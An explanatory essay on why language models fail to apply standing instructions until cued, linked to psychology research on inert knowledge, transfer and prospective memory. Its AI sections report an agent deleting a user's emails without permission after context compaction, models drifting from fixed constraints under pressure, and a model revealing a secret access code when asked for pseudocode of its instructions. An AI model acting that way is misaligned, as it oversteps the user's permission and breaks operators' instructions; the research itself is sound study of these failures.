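# Why language models leave instructions in their context unused until something cues them

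## What it means for an instruction to sit unused

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies that build products on these models steer them mostly by putting plain-language instructions at the start of a conversation and relying on the model to follow them throughout. The model often does, but sometimes it breaks an instruction, recites it correctly when someone asks about it, and then corrects the mistake. Psychologists call a similar lapse in people "inert knowledge", which means that a person has learned something and can state it but does not use it where it would help.

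In an invented example, a travel company runs an assistant whose instructions include the line "Every price you give must include tax." A customer wants three nights in a city for under $600. The assistant finds a hotel at $180 a night, before a 12 percent tax, and proposes it at $540. The customer then asks whether the assistant has any rule about quoting prices. It replies that every price must include tax, and corrects the total to $604.80, which is over the budget. The instruction was in the assistant's context from the start, but the assistant applied it only after the customer's question.

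### Context, triggers and cues

A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next words, including the instructions, the conversation so far, search results and documents. Training has given the assistant general knowledge about hotels and taxes, but this company's rule and this customer's budget appear only in the context.

The system prompt is the part of the context that a developer or operator writes before the conversation starts. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems through natural language, distinguishes user prompts, which express the immediate request, from system-level instructions, which set higher-priority constraints that should persist across interactions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, ranks messages from OpenAI above those from a product's developer, and the developer's above the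 user's. The output of tools such as web search has no authority by default. The term "system prompt" loosely covers messages from both OpenAI and the developer.

The tax rule is a standing instruction, meaning that it applies whenever its conditions arise, not only to the next reply. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a similar kind of instruction, the side constraint. This is a user's requirement about how the work should proceed, and it holds until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. Removing a side constraint leaves the task's goal intact, so the loss is hard to spot, just as a trip plan that lists prices without tax still looks like a good plan.

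A trigger is the event that makes a standing instruction apply, which in the example is quoting a price. A cue is anything in the present situation that brings the instruction into use, as the customer's question did. A trigger may or may not work as a cue. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of test conversations to study this difference. In one, a user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later remarks, "I've arrived." A useful assistant would mention the cello, but nothing in the remark refers to it. In three of the benchmark's five categories, more than 94 percent of the triggers share no content word with the earlier statement that makes them matter. In a category built on explicit rules, only 5 percent lack such an overlap, and the models did unusually well, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the shared words working as a cue.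 By the same reasoning, if the customer had asked for "the total with taxes and fees", that phrase would have been both the trigger and a cue.

### Available, noticed, weighed, carried out

A standing instruction governs what a model writes only if four conditions are met. The instruction must be in the context, and the model must detect that it applies now, give it enough weight against the other demands of the moment, and carry it out at the point where it matters. If any of these conditions fails, the customer can get the same wrong figure of $540.

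Suppose the conversation has run for hours, and the company's software has replaced the early part with a summary that leaves out the tax rule. The instruction is then no longer available. A question about pricing rules would not bring it back, and the assistant could only guess or answer that it has no such rule.

Now suppose the rule is still in the context, but the assistant fails to notice it. The assistant compares neighborhoods, checks dates, and copies the hotel's listed price into the plan. If it writes out any reasoning, that reasoning doesn't mention tax.

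In another version, the model mentions the rule in its reasoning, compares it with the customer's $600 limit, and chooses the pre-tax figure because that one fits. This is an override, because the model recalled the instruction but acted against it after giving something else more weight. Kruthof (2026) reports a likely real case in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Kruthof gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, then asked them, turn after turn, to make their proposals more novel and to add components. The proposals strayed from the constraints even though the models could still restate them almost perfectly. Requests for novelty compete directly with limits on a design, so the likely explanation is that the models gave the requests more weight, though Kruthof does not claim to have established a mechanism.

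Last, the model may reach $604.80 in its reasoning but still put $540 in the finished table. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a failure of this kind. A system instruction contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

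Kariyappa and Suh study conflicts between instructions of different rank, and they divide failures into instruction identification, conflict resolution and response realization. These correspond closely to noticing, weighing and carrying out. They need no category for availability because they built the conversations and know that the instruction is there. They read the model's reasoning trace, the working text that some models write before an answer, and assign each failure to the earliest stage that broke. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, use the same procedure on systems that keep notes outside the context. They check whether the system stored a fact, kept the important details when summarizing, and retrieved the fact, and then whether the model used it. The order matters because a model can't ignore a note that never reached it.

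The most common type of failure differs from model to model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies the three-way split to eight models given two conflicting tasks. Identification accounted for 53.9 percent of Gemma4-12B-it's failures but none of Qwen3.6-27B's, 97.5 percent of which fell under realization. These figures cover only responses that matched neither task, so they exclude cases where a model did the wrong one. Still, the models differ so much that a single explanation for all of them looks unlikely.

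The four stages are a way of sorting failures, not a description of what happens inside a neural network. An instruction is "noticed" when the model starts treating it as relevant to the current output, which implies nothing about awareness. The reasoning trace is imperfect evidence of this, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it as a diagnostic aid rather than an infallible record of the underlying computation. Models that drop a formatting rule while solving a problem behave like people who forget something they meant to do later, but the causes may differ. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, is similarly careful and calls the models' behavior a "functional analog" of this human forgetfulness.

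### What an inert instruction is not

An instruction is inert when it goes unused only because the model doesn't notice that it applies. The text is in the context and the model can state it when asked, but doesn't use it when the trigger arrives. This definition excludes cases where the model recalls the instruction but gives something else more weight, because a reminder makes up for a failure to notice but may only repeat what is already in the model's reasoning in those cases.

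Losing an instruction from the context is the failure that looks most like leaving it unused. Wang and colleagues had an agent review an email inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction not to act until the user said so. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), software condensed it into a summary, which is called compaction. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. To the user, the agent would seem to have understood the rule and then stopped following it, although the rule was no longer in its context. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in ChatGPT, where very long conversations lose part of their history and the user may not know which part the model can still see.

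When the researchers in the inbox experiment restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent broke the instruction even though it was present, recent and plainly worded, so missing text cannot be the only cause of the deletions.

Ambiguous wording is a separate problem from an unused instruction. Suppose the city charges a tourist fee that guests pay at the desk. A model that leaves the fee out may have followed the tax rule but read "tax" narrowly. The remedy is to clarify the rule or ask whoever wrote it. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for automated judges, likewise treats forgetting an earlier directive and failing to ask about an unclear request as two separate flaws.

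A model may also lack the skill or the information to comply, for instance if it cannot find out the local tax rate. OpenAI wants its models to say so in such cases and to follow the remaining instructions. If a model says nothing, its inability can look like neglect, and experimenters have to avoid confusing the two. Zhang and colleagues cut each of their conversations down to the earlier statement and the trigger, and kept only the scenarios that a leading model could then solve. This shows that the task is feasible, but not that every weaker model in the comparison could do it, so it is worth running the short version separately for those models.

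Finally, refusing an instruction is different from leaving it unused, because a model has to notice an instruction to refuse it. If the travel company told its assistant to hide a compulsory fee from customers and the assistant declined, a rule against deceiving people would have outweighed the instruction, which is quite possibly the right result.

### Asked and unasked tests

To call an instruction inert, we have to show that it was available when it had no effect. The usual method relies on reasoning that is older than language models. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto. The words were grouped under category names, such as "weapons" for bomb and cannon. Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half had sheets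 with the category names printed on them. The names made a reliable difference on eight of the nine lists. The largest difference was on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled 19.8 more words on average, an advantage of 126 percent.

Both groups had heard the same lists under the same conditions, so the difference had to arise during the test. The students with blank sheets must have retained many words that they could not recall. Tulving and Pearlstone call such words available but not accessible, and they stress that this inference is sound only if everything is kept constant until the test begins.

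This condition is easy to meet with a model, because an experimenter can use exactly the same context twice. The experimenter asks directly about an instruction or fact in one copy (the asked test), and in the other sets up a situation where it ought to matter but nobody mentions it (the unasked test). *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, though it involves a fact rather than an instruction. An AI diary companion had recommended music to a user, including Bruno Mars and Ryuichi Sakamoto. In a later session, the user planned to relax with that music. The companion wished the user a peaceful moment but didn't name any artists. When the researchers asked the same model, with the same context, which upbeat artist it had suggested, it answered "Bruno Mars".

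The asked and unasked tests have to run on separate copies of the conversation, because asking about an instruction cues the model to use it. In the travel example, the customer's question changed what came next in the conversation. That helped the customer, but the conversation could no longer be used to measure what the model would have done unasked. Kruthof therefore asks the question in a forked copy of the conversation and never shows the answer to the model that continues the task. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, run their two tests in separate sessions for the same reason. One of their asked tests is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The matching unasked test requests a plan for a spring picnic, to see whether the plan allows for the user's pollen allergy.

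Each pair of tests has four possible outcomes: the model passes both, fails both, knows without acting, or acts without knowing. That last possibility is why behavior alone is not enough, since a sensible picnic plan may owe nothing to the user's history. Feng and colleagues condense the results into a utilization rate:

utilization rate = (known and acted on) ÷ (known and acted on + known but not acted on)

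The calculation excludes items that the model could not recall, so poor recall is not counted as poor use. The models in that study also rarely guessed correctly, answering fewer than 3 percent of the direct questions correctly without any conversation history. For cases when the model is not asked directly, Zhang and colleagues confirm that the trigger alone does not produce the right reminder. On several benchmarks, the gap remains wide after such precautions.

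Passing the asked test shows that the information was in the context and that the model could retrieve it when prompted. Kruthof claims no more than this, because restating a brief that is still in the context tests only whether the constraints remain legible and reproducible on demand, not whether the model remembers them. The comparison also does not show why the information went unused in the other copy. A direct question points to the instruction and removes competing demands, since the model can state a rule about prices without searching for hotels or working within a budget. The gap between the two tests therefore includes cases where the model did not notice the instruction, where something else overrode it, and where the model decided to follow it but made a mistake.

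Sumida and colleagues have direct evidence that a model can notice relevant details and still not use them. They split the companion's work into two calls. The first listed specific details from earlier conversations that were relevant to the user's message, and the second wrote the reply with that list as notes. The list contained the right details in 48 cases, and in 37 of those the reply still left them out. Failure to find the details can't explain those omissions. The actual cause is less clear, because a friendly reply doesn't have to name the artists, whereas the tax rule is mandatory.

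The correction in the travel example is just as ambiguous. An assistant that had never considered the rule would correct itself after the customer's question. So might one that had set the rule aside to stay within the budget, because the question makes the rule more important. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by looking for the rule in the reasoning trace, or by rerunning the conversation with only the $600 limit removed. If the assistant still quotes $540, the budget was not the reason it left the rule unused.

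## Inert knowledge and failed transfer in people

The idea of inert knowledge goes back to the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who warned against "inert ideas" in a 1916 address to the Mathematical Association in England. The address became the title essay of *The Aims of Education* (1929). Inert ideas are "merely received into the mind without being utilized, or tested". For example, a class drilled from a textbook may learn to solve quadratic equations and still have no use for them. Whitehead put much of the blame on examinations set by outsiders, because they reward students for memorizing answers to expected questions. Each question on such an examination also cues the knowledge needed to answer it, so the examination doesn't show whether students would use that knowledge without a cue. Whitehead's remedy was to teach a few important ideas and have children apply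 them to their own lives from the start.

Whitehead offered no experiments, and his complaint covers several problems, including ideas that nobody ever has occasion to use. Researchers need a narrower definition. A person's knowledge is inert in a situation if it would help there and the person could apply it if told it was relevant, but doesn't use it. Someone who can recite the quadratic formula but can't put numbers into it lacks a skill, which is a different problem. The definition refers to a particular situation because the same formula may come to mind at once in an algebra class and never in a physics laboratory. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying what was learned in one situation to a different one, so inert knowledge is one form of failed transfer.

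### The general and the tumor

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) reports the best-known experiments on this. They used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet. People seldom find it. In Duncker's own study, only 2 of 42 did, both after prompting.

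Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road to converge on the fortress.

The researchers first tested whether people could use the story at all. They gave students the story, told them it might contain hints, and let them look back at it while they worked on the tumor problem. About three quarters produced the solution in full or in part, compared with 8 percent of students who had no story. In another version, the general wanted to stage an impressive parade instead of an attack, which kept the solution the same but made his problem less similar to the tumor problem. With that story, 49 percent succeeded.

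The later experiments tested whether people would think of the story themselves. In one, students memorized three stories for what they thought was a study of recall, with the general's story in the middle. After a break of a few minutes, they received the tumor problem. Some were also told that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint. Another experiment used only the general's story and gave the hint after students had tried the problem once.

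| What the students had | Solved the tumor problem |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Story at hand, with hint | 76% of 47 |
| Story memorized among three, with hint | 92% of 12 |
| Story memorized among three, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Story memorized alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after the hint | 76% |

Even the 20 percent may overstate how many students used the stories without a hint. It represents three of 15 students, and two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories. Twelve of the 15 reported that they had not thought of using the stories.

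Students could fail for several reasons, and comparing the hint and no-hint groups shows which one explains most of the failures. A student might have forgotten the story, remembered it but been unable to turn soldiers into rays, or been able to do both but never connected the story to the problem. Without the hint group, a solution rate of 20 percent would fit any of these. Gick and Holyoak assigned students to the groups at random, and both groups had recalled the story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The hint didn't describe the solution or identify the story, but almost everyone who got it succeeded. Most of the students who failed without it must therefore have lacked only the thought that a story might help.

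Success after the hint shows that a person can apply the knowledge as well as recall it, which extends Tulving and Pearlstone's reasoning about word lists. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing performance with and without the hint as a common way to study how people retrieve earlier problems.

A hint may still do more than bring a story to mind. Gick and Holyoak point out that students who had memorized three stories could simply try each one, which would be hopeless if they had to try everything they remembered. They also suggest that a recall task directs attention to exact wording, and that the hint may lead people to reconsider the story in more general terms. If so, some of the students without the hint remembered the story in a form that was hard to use. The groups were small, and all the experiments used the same target problem.

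### Answers that people had just read

People perhaps unsurprisingly overlook a war story as a source of medical ideas, because the two subjects are so different. Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983), in *Constraints on access in a problem solving context*, used source material much closer to the problems, which were riddles. In one, a man in a small American town has married 20 women from the same town, all of them still living, without divorcing any of them or breaking the law. Another asks how a psychic can tell the score of any baseball game before it starts.

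Some students read sentences that all but gave away the answers to riddles they would see later, such as "A minister marries several people each week", and rated how true each sentence was. Students who were then told that the sentences would help did very well on the riddles. Those who weren't told solved no more riddles than students who had never seen the sentences. *Memory access* (Adams, Kasserman and colleagues, 1988) reports that the original researchers had expected even the uninformed students to make the connection, because it was so obvious.

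The sentences had not come to mind for the uninformed students, so this was a failure to notice rather than an override. Perfetto and colleagues tested whether the students had thought of the minister and dismissed the idea, and they rejected that explanation.

In the same experiments, after the researchers told students that the sentences held the answers, students did worse on riddles they had already attempted than on new ones. Perfetto and colleagues attribute this to interference from the students' own poor answers, which the riddle brought to mind instead of the relevant sentence. Adams and colleagues found the same pattern, so a hint given after a failed attempt may help less than one given before it.

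People can fail to connect even identical items. Adams and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had participants learn pairs such as C-21 until they knew them all, then start a second list that contained one of the old pairs. Sixty-three percent of participants didn't notice the repetition. These participants took as many trials to learn the old pair as a new one.

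### What brings an earlier case to mind

People can fail to use knowledge that fits a problem, so something other than fit must determine what they remember. Brian Ross investigated this in *Remindings and Their Effects in Learning a Cognitive Skill* (1984), where a reminding is the experience of one situation calling up an earlier one. Ross taught students six principles of probability, each through a problem with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Each test problem had a story line that resembled the one taught with the correct principle, the one taught with a wrong principle, or none of them. Students did better when the story line resembled the correct example than when it was unrelated, and worse when it resembled a wrong one. In a later study, Ross found that the story line strongly affected which earlier problem people thought of but had little effect on whether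 they applied its principle correctly.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) summarize Ross's results in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* and set out to separate the two kinds of resemblance more cleanly. Surface similarity means shared characters, objects and settings. Structural similarity means shared relations, above all the same pattern of causes. In one of their stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk offers the hunter some feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a structural match, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells the attacker its advanced computers, and wins a promise of peace. In a surface match, an eagle gives away feathers and then dies from an arrow fitted with them.

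Students read 20 such stories along with some fillers. A week later they read new stories and wrote down any old one that came to mind. All the new stories shared individual events with the old ones, but they varied in the rest:

| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Rated soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and causal structure | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
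| Causal structure only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Other people rated soundness by judging how well one story would let them predict the other. Shared characters raised recall by 44 percentage points, whether or not the causes matched, while shared causes raised it by only 3. Shared causes raised the soundness ratings more than shared characters did. People mostly recalled stories that they would judge to be poor guides, and failed to recall the good ones.

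Gentner and colleagues tested whether the students had stored the causal structure and still remembered it. They asked students which of two new stories better matched a story from the week before. When both options had characters like those in the original, students picked the one with the same causal structure 82 percent of the time, so they must have kept the structure in memory. When neither option had similar characters, they picked it only 55 percent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing, so they needed the surface resemblance to retrieve the structure.

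The researchers also built a computer simulation that shows how this pattern could arise. It searches memory in two stages. The first reduces each story to a list of how often each concept occurs in it, and compares two lists by multiplying the matching counts and adding up the results:

match score = Σ (count of concept *i* in the new story × count of concept *i* in the stored story)

This calculation takes little enough computation to run on everything in memory, but it ignores who did what to whom and in what order. Only the best match, and any that score within 10 percent of it, go on to a second stage that compares causal structure in detail. A story with a similar causal structure but different vocabulary therefore tends to drop out before that stage. On nine of the story sets, the simulation reproduced the order in which people recalled the four kinds of match. This supports the two-stage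 idea but doesn't prove that human memory works this way.

Structure does influence recall somewhat. In the first experiment of the series, people recalled the old story 44 percent of the time when the new story matched its structure, and 25 percent of the time when the two shared only events. Using versions of the tumor problem, Holyoak and Koh (1987) found that surface and structure contributed about equally to whether people thought of an earlier case without a hint. Gentner and colleagues reply that people trying to solve a problem may discard useless remindings before reporting them, which would make memory look more sensitive to structure than it is.

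Surface resemblance isn't always enough, either. The riddle about the much-married man and the sentence about the minister share a topic and a verb, yet students still missed the connection. Adams and colleagues suspected that this was because the students had been judging whether the sentences were true, which takes a different kind of thinking from solving a riddle. Memory tends to work better when a later task calls for the same kind of thinking as the earlier one. So they reworded the sentences as puzzles with solutions, such as "It is possible to marry several people each week if one is a minister." Students who heard this form solved significantly more riddles without being told of any connection.

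A second experiment mixed the two kinds of sentence, and students benefited only on the riddles whose own clues had the puzzle form. If the puzzle-like sentences had helped simply by making students suspect that the two tasks belonged together, hearing a few of them should have helped with every riddle.

### Three explanations and their remedies

In *Inert Knowledge* (1996), the educational psychologists Renkl, Mandl and Gruber group explanations for inert knowledge into three types. The first holds that the knowledge is intact but the processes that should draw on it fail. The second holds that the learner has stored the knowledge in a form that is hard to use. The third holds that knowledge is always tied partly to the situation in which people acquire it, so we should expect them to fail to use it elsewhere.

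The hint experiments are the best evidence for the first family, since one sentence was enough to make the knowledge useful. But an outside hint only helps when someone else already knows what is relevant. A more lasting remedy is to store knowledge with a description of the circumstances that call for it. The reworded sentence does this for the bare fact "Ministers marry people" by starting with the puzzling circumstance and then giving the fact that resolves it. The same idea appears in research on delayed intentions. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt argues that using an earlier story on a new problem is much like remembering to carry out a planned action.

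If the form of the knowledge is at fault, the learner needs a better one, usually a schema, which is a general description of a type of problem and its solution. For the general and the doctor, it would be roughly "when one large force would do damage on the way, send several small ones that meet at the target". In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave people one story and asked them to summarize it, told them the underlying principle, or showed them a diagram of it. None of these helped much. When people instead read two stories with the same solution and described how they were alike, many worked out the schema for themselves, and those with better schemas were more likely to solve the new problem. The stated principle and the diagram also helped considerably when people had two stories.

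Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who extended this work, note that people given two stories did better than people given one, both before and after the hint. The improvement before the hint may mean just that the schema came to mind more easily. The improvement after the hint means that people could also apply what they knew more successfully, which the first family of explanations does not predict.

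Comparing cases has since become the main remedy of this kind, and Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call it the best-established way to get people to transfer relational knowledge. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) had management students study the same two cases, which illustrated one negotiating strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as those who analyzed the cases one at a time. Both groups had read the same material, so the difference must come from how they studied it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lining up two cases makes their common structure more prominent, and the learner may keep that structure as an abstract schema, especially if it has a name.

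The third family implies that people should learn in the situations where they will need the knowledge, or in close imitations of them, as apprentices do. The experiments give this view some support. Gick and Holyoak presented their story as a memory exercise, and they compare the result to students' failure to see that something from one class bears on a problem in another. The effect of the hint is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the view. A student who solves the same problem in the same room after reading one more sentence evidently had the knowledge already. A defender could answer that the sentence changes the situation by turning two unrelated tasks into one. That answer is coherent, but it makes "tied to the situation" hard to distinguish from "not accessed without a cue".

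The second and third families also cover cases outside the strict definition of inert knowledge. In the experiment with a single memorized story, 24 percent of the students never found the solution, even with the hint. A failure to notice the story's relevance can't fully explain this. Their knowledge may have been badly organized, or they may have found the analogy too difficult.

### How rare transfer is

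Some psychologists think these experiments understate the problem. In *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993), Douglas Detterman argues that transfer is rare, and that many of the studies reporting it got their results by more or less telling people to use what they had just learned. By that standard, the 92 percent success rate after a hint shows that students can follow a suggestion, and only the 20 percent counts as transfer. He concludes that schools should teach people directly what they need to know, in conditions close to those where they will use it.

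Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, reply that the two sides have been comparing unlike things. They propose describing each study by what was learned, how the researchers measured it, and whether people had to recognize for themselves that it applied. They would also record how far the new situation differs from the old in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. By this scheme, the subject changed greatly in the tumor experiments, from war to medicine, and the purpose changed from memorizing to solving. Little else changed, since the students did everything on paper in one session. A low rate of transfer there doesn't show whether people would transfer what they learned if the subject stayed the same and ten years went by.

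The same result can also be used to argue that transfer succeeds or that it fails. Gentner and colleagues (1993) report that about 30 percent of people solved the tumor problem unprompted when they had been given the story, compared with 10 percent of those who had not. They conclude that people can spontaneously transfer an idea to good effect, but that the great majority fail to. The story tripled the success rate, but the unprompted rate was still less than half of the roughly 75 percent who could use the story once they had a hint.

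Another reply is that the standard experiment usually shows people the solution before the problem, when they have no reason to look for its uses. Christensen and Schunn (2005) instead gave people a useful analogy while a problem was still unsolved. People used it without being told to, and they did better than they usually did after unrelated tasks. Gick and Holyoak had tried the same order in 1980 and found no benefit. Of the students who worked on the tumor problem first, 35 percent solved it just after reading the story, against 41 percent of those who read the story first. Their students had to memorize the story and write it out, which may have kept their attention on its wording, but nobody has shown that this explains the different results.

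Laboratory participants are also mostly novices, who may lack the knowledge to recognize a good analogy. Expertise seems to help people judge the analogies they recall more than it helps them recall the right ones. Gentner and colleagues describe a study of mathematical problems by Laura Novick (1988) in which experts, like novices, often began by recalling a problem that was only superficially similar, but the experts rejected it more quickly.

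## Remembering to act when the moment comes

Nobody told the students in the hint experiments beforehand that the general's story would be useful. Someone who promises to mail a letter on the way home has an easier task, because they know what to do and when to do it, but they may still walk past the mailbox. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention at a later time or event, usually while busy with something else. Retrospective memory is memory for facts and past events, which people can show by answering questions.

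Prospective memory partly depends on retrospective memory, since a person who has completely forgotten the promise can't keep it. But the person also has to think of the letter at the mailbox, where nobody asks about it. In *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval*, McDaniel and Einstein (2000) seek to explain how people recall what they meant to do without being asked to search their memory. Remembering the letter also differs from transfer because the plan already specifies the occasion, so the person doesn't have to discover that an idea from one subject bears on another. The letter is therefore a closer parallel than the general's story to a standing instruction such as "Every price you give must include tax."

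### The laboratory task

*Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) introduced the experiment that most later research builds on. The experimenter asks participants to press a particular key whenever a target event occurs during an ongoing task, such as a test of short-term memory. Nobody reminds them of the key once the task is under way. In the original version, the target was the word "rake", according to *Prospective Memory*, a 2011 journal editorial.

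Einstein and McDaniel gave this test to younger and older adults, along with three tests of retrospective memory. They expected the older group to do much worse at pressing the key, because they thought aging mainly disrupts remembering that people have to start for themselves. The age groups did differ on the retrospective tests, but older people did not do worse with the key in either experiment. Scores on the retrospective tests also didn't reliably predict who would press it. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, but it suggests that what people can recall when asked is a poor predictor of what they will remember to do.

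Some intentions depend on a time instead of an event, such as taking a pill at six o'clock. People usually do worse with these in the laboratory, perhaps because nothing on the screen changes when the moment comes. But *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* (2026) reports the reverse for a computerized task about household chores.

### Watching for the target or waiting for it to register

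One explanation of how people catch the target is that they watch for it. The psychologist Rebekah Smith argued in 2003 that prospective memory succeeds only when people devote some attention to preparing for the target. Attention is limited, so this preparation should slow the ongoing task even when no target is on the screen. Researchers measure the slowing by comparing people who have the extra intention with people who do only the ongoing task:

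cost = average response time with the intention − average response time without it

Smith had participants judge whether strings of letters were real words, and press a key whenever one of six target words they had learned appeared. According to *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (2015), intending to press the key slowed their judgments substantially, and those who slowed down most also remembered to press it most often. This fits the idea that watching for the target words helps, although careful people might be both slower and more reliable.

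Smith's view is often called constant monitoring, which overstates it. Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, note that Smith's group does not think people must prepare continuously from the moment they form an intention. Someone can forget about the letter all day, as long as the preparation is in place on the walk home. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, similarly describe monitoring as strategic, meaning that people watch more closely where they expect targets and relax elsewhere.

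McDaniel and Einstein's alternative, the multiprocess framework, holds that people sometimes monitor for the event and sometimes rely on the event itself to bring the intention to mind, which they call spontaneous retrieval. According to Meier and Cottini, which route people use depends on how much the mental work of spotting the target overlaps with that of the ongoing task. Suppose again that the task is to judge whether strings of letters are words. If the target is any word containing the syllable "ENT", a participant can judge every string correctly without attending to syllables, so spotting the target takes an additional check. If the target is the word "rake", reading it for the main task may be enough. The multiprocess framework predicts that looking for the syllable will worsen performance on the main task but looking for "rake" will not, while Smith's account predicts that both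 will.

The evidence has not settled the matter. In 2005 Einstein and colleagues set out conditions under which remembering an intention should not slow people down on their ongoing task. Smith and colleagues met those conditions in experiments published in 2007 and still found slowing. Einstein and McDaniel then argued that spontaneous retrieval need not be automatic, and Smith replied that, in that case, whether people slow down becomes much less interesting. This seems right, because a theory that allows retrieval to use some attention is also compatible with a little slowing. Response times are also an indirect measure of monitoring, since people may slow down out of general caution. In *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*, Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022) used eye movements to measure monitoring more precisely.

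### Distinctive targets and busy people

Einstein and McDaniel found that people remembered to act more often when the target was unfamiliar or when they had external aids. An unfamiliar word probably stands out more, and it has fewer other associations to compete with the intention.

Even a good target works only if the person who sees it has some attention to spare. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025) describes two experiments in which researchers encouraged participants to rely on spontaneous retrieval and then gave them a second task to do at the same time. A moderately demanding task did no detectable harm to retrieval, but generating random numbers disrupted it. Seeing the mailbox may therefore not remind someone who is absorbed in a difficult phone call.

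Peper and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, tested whether reminders make up for this kind of pressure. In their first three experiments, reminders helped more under a heavy memory load than under a light one. In the fourth, which varied the reminders' content, reminders improved performance only when they gave both the target and the action. Participants did not slow down on the ongoing task as they improved, so they weren't simply working harder. They seem to have needed the connection between the event and the response.

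### Knowing the rule and ignoring it

Some patients with frontal lobe damage fail to follow an instruction even as they repeat it. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. Another patient was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he kept cutting and said, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." Duncan and colleagues retell both cases in *The central executive component of working memory*, a research report from the early 1990s, and describe a task that produces a similar lapse in healthy people.

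In each trial of this task, a screen shows 13 pairs of side-by-side letters or digits, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The participant has to watch only the side named in a message at the start, left or right, repeating its letters aloud and ignoring its digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second. A plus means watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus means watch the left.

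To make sure everyone knew the rule about the signs, the researchers asked each participant what the signs meant after a practice trial, and repeated the rule and the practice until the answer was right. Throughout the task, a piece of paper with the word PLUS lay on the table to the participant's right, and one with MINUS lay to the left. Most of the 90 adults, aged 29 to 47, picked up the task fairly quickly, but 15 ignored the signs for the whole first block of 12 trials. Fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 stated the rule correctly afterwards. Five of seven patients with frontal damage also failed the first block.

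Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, named this phenomenon "goal neglect" and defined it as disregarding a task requirement that one has understood and remembered. People are most likely to do this when the task is new, they get little feedback on their errors, and they must meet several requirements at once.

People who neglected the rule seldom recovered on their own. Sixteen of the 90 adults failed throughout the first eight trials, and only one of them succeeded in the next four. Before the second block, the experimenters asked everyone to repeat the rule. After every trial, they also asked half the participants which sign they had seen, which side they had watched, and whether they had been correct. Seven of the 15 who had still been failing then started following the signs and completed the rest of the task correctly. The questions after each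 trial had the stronger effect, but some people improved after only repeating the rule. Being asked about the task worked as a cue, just as the customer's question did for the travel assistant.

A second study tested 41 people aged 60 to 70. For half of them, the experimenters replaced the questions with large on-screen arrows pointing at the sign. Some people improved with each method, but the overall gain was not statistically significant. The experimenters then pointed out every error and asked for a correction, and by the end every participant had succeeded. This feedback also gave people practice and showed that the experimenters cared about the rule, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. But the participants' eventual success shows that they were capable of switching sides in time.

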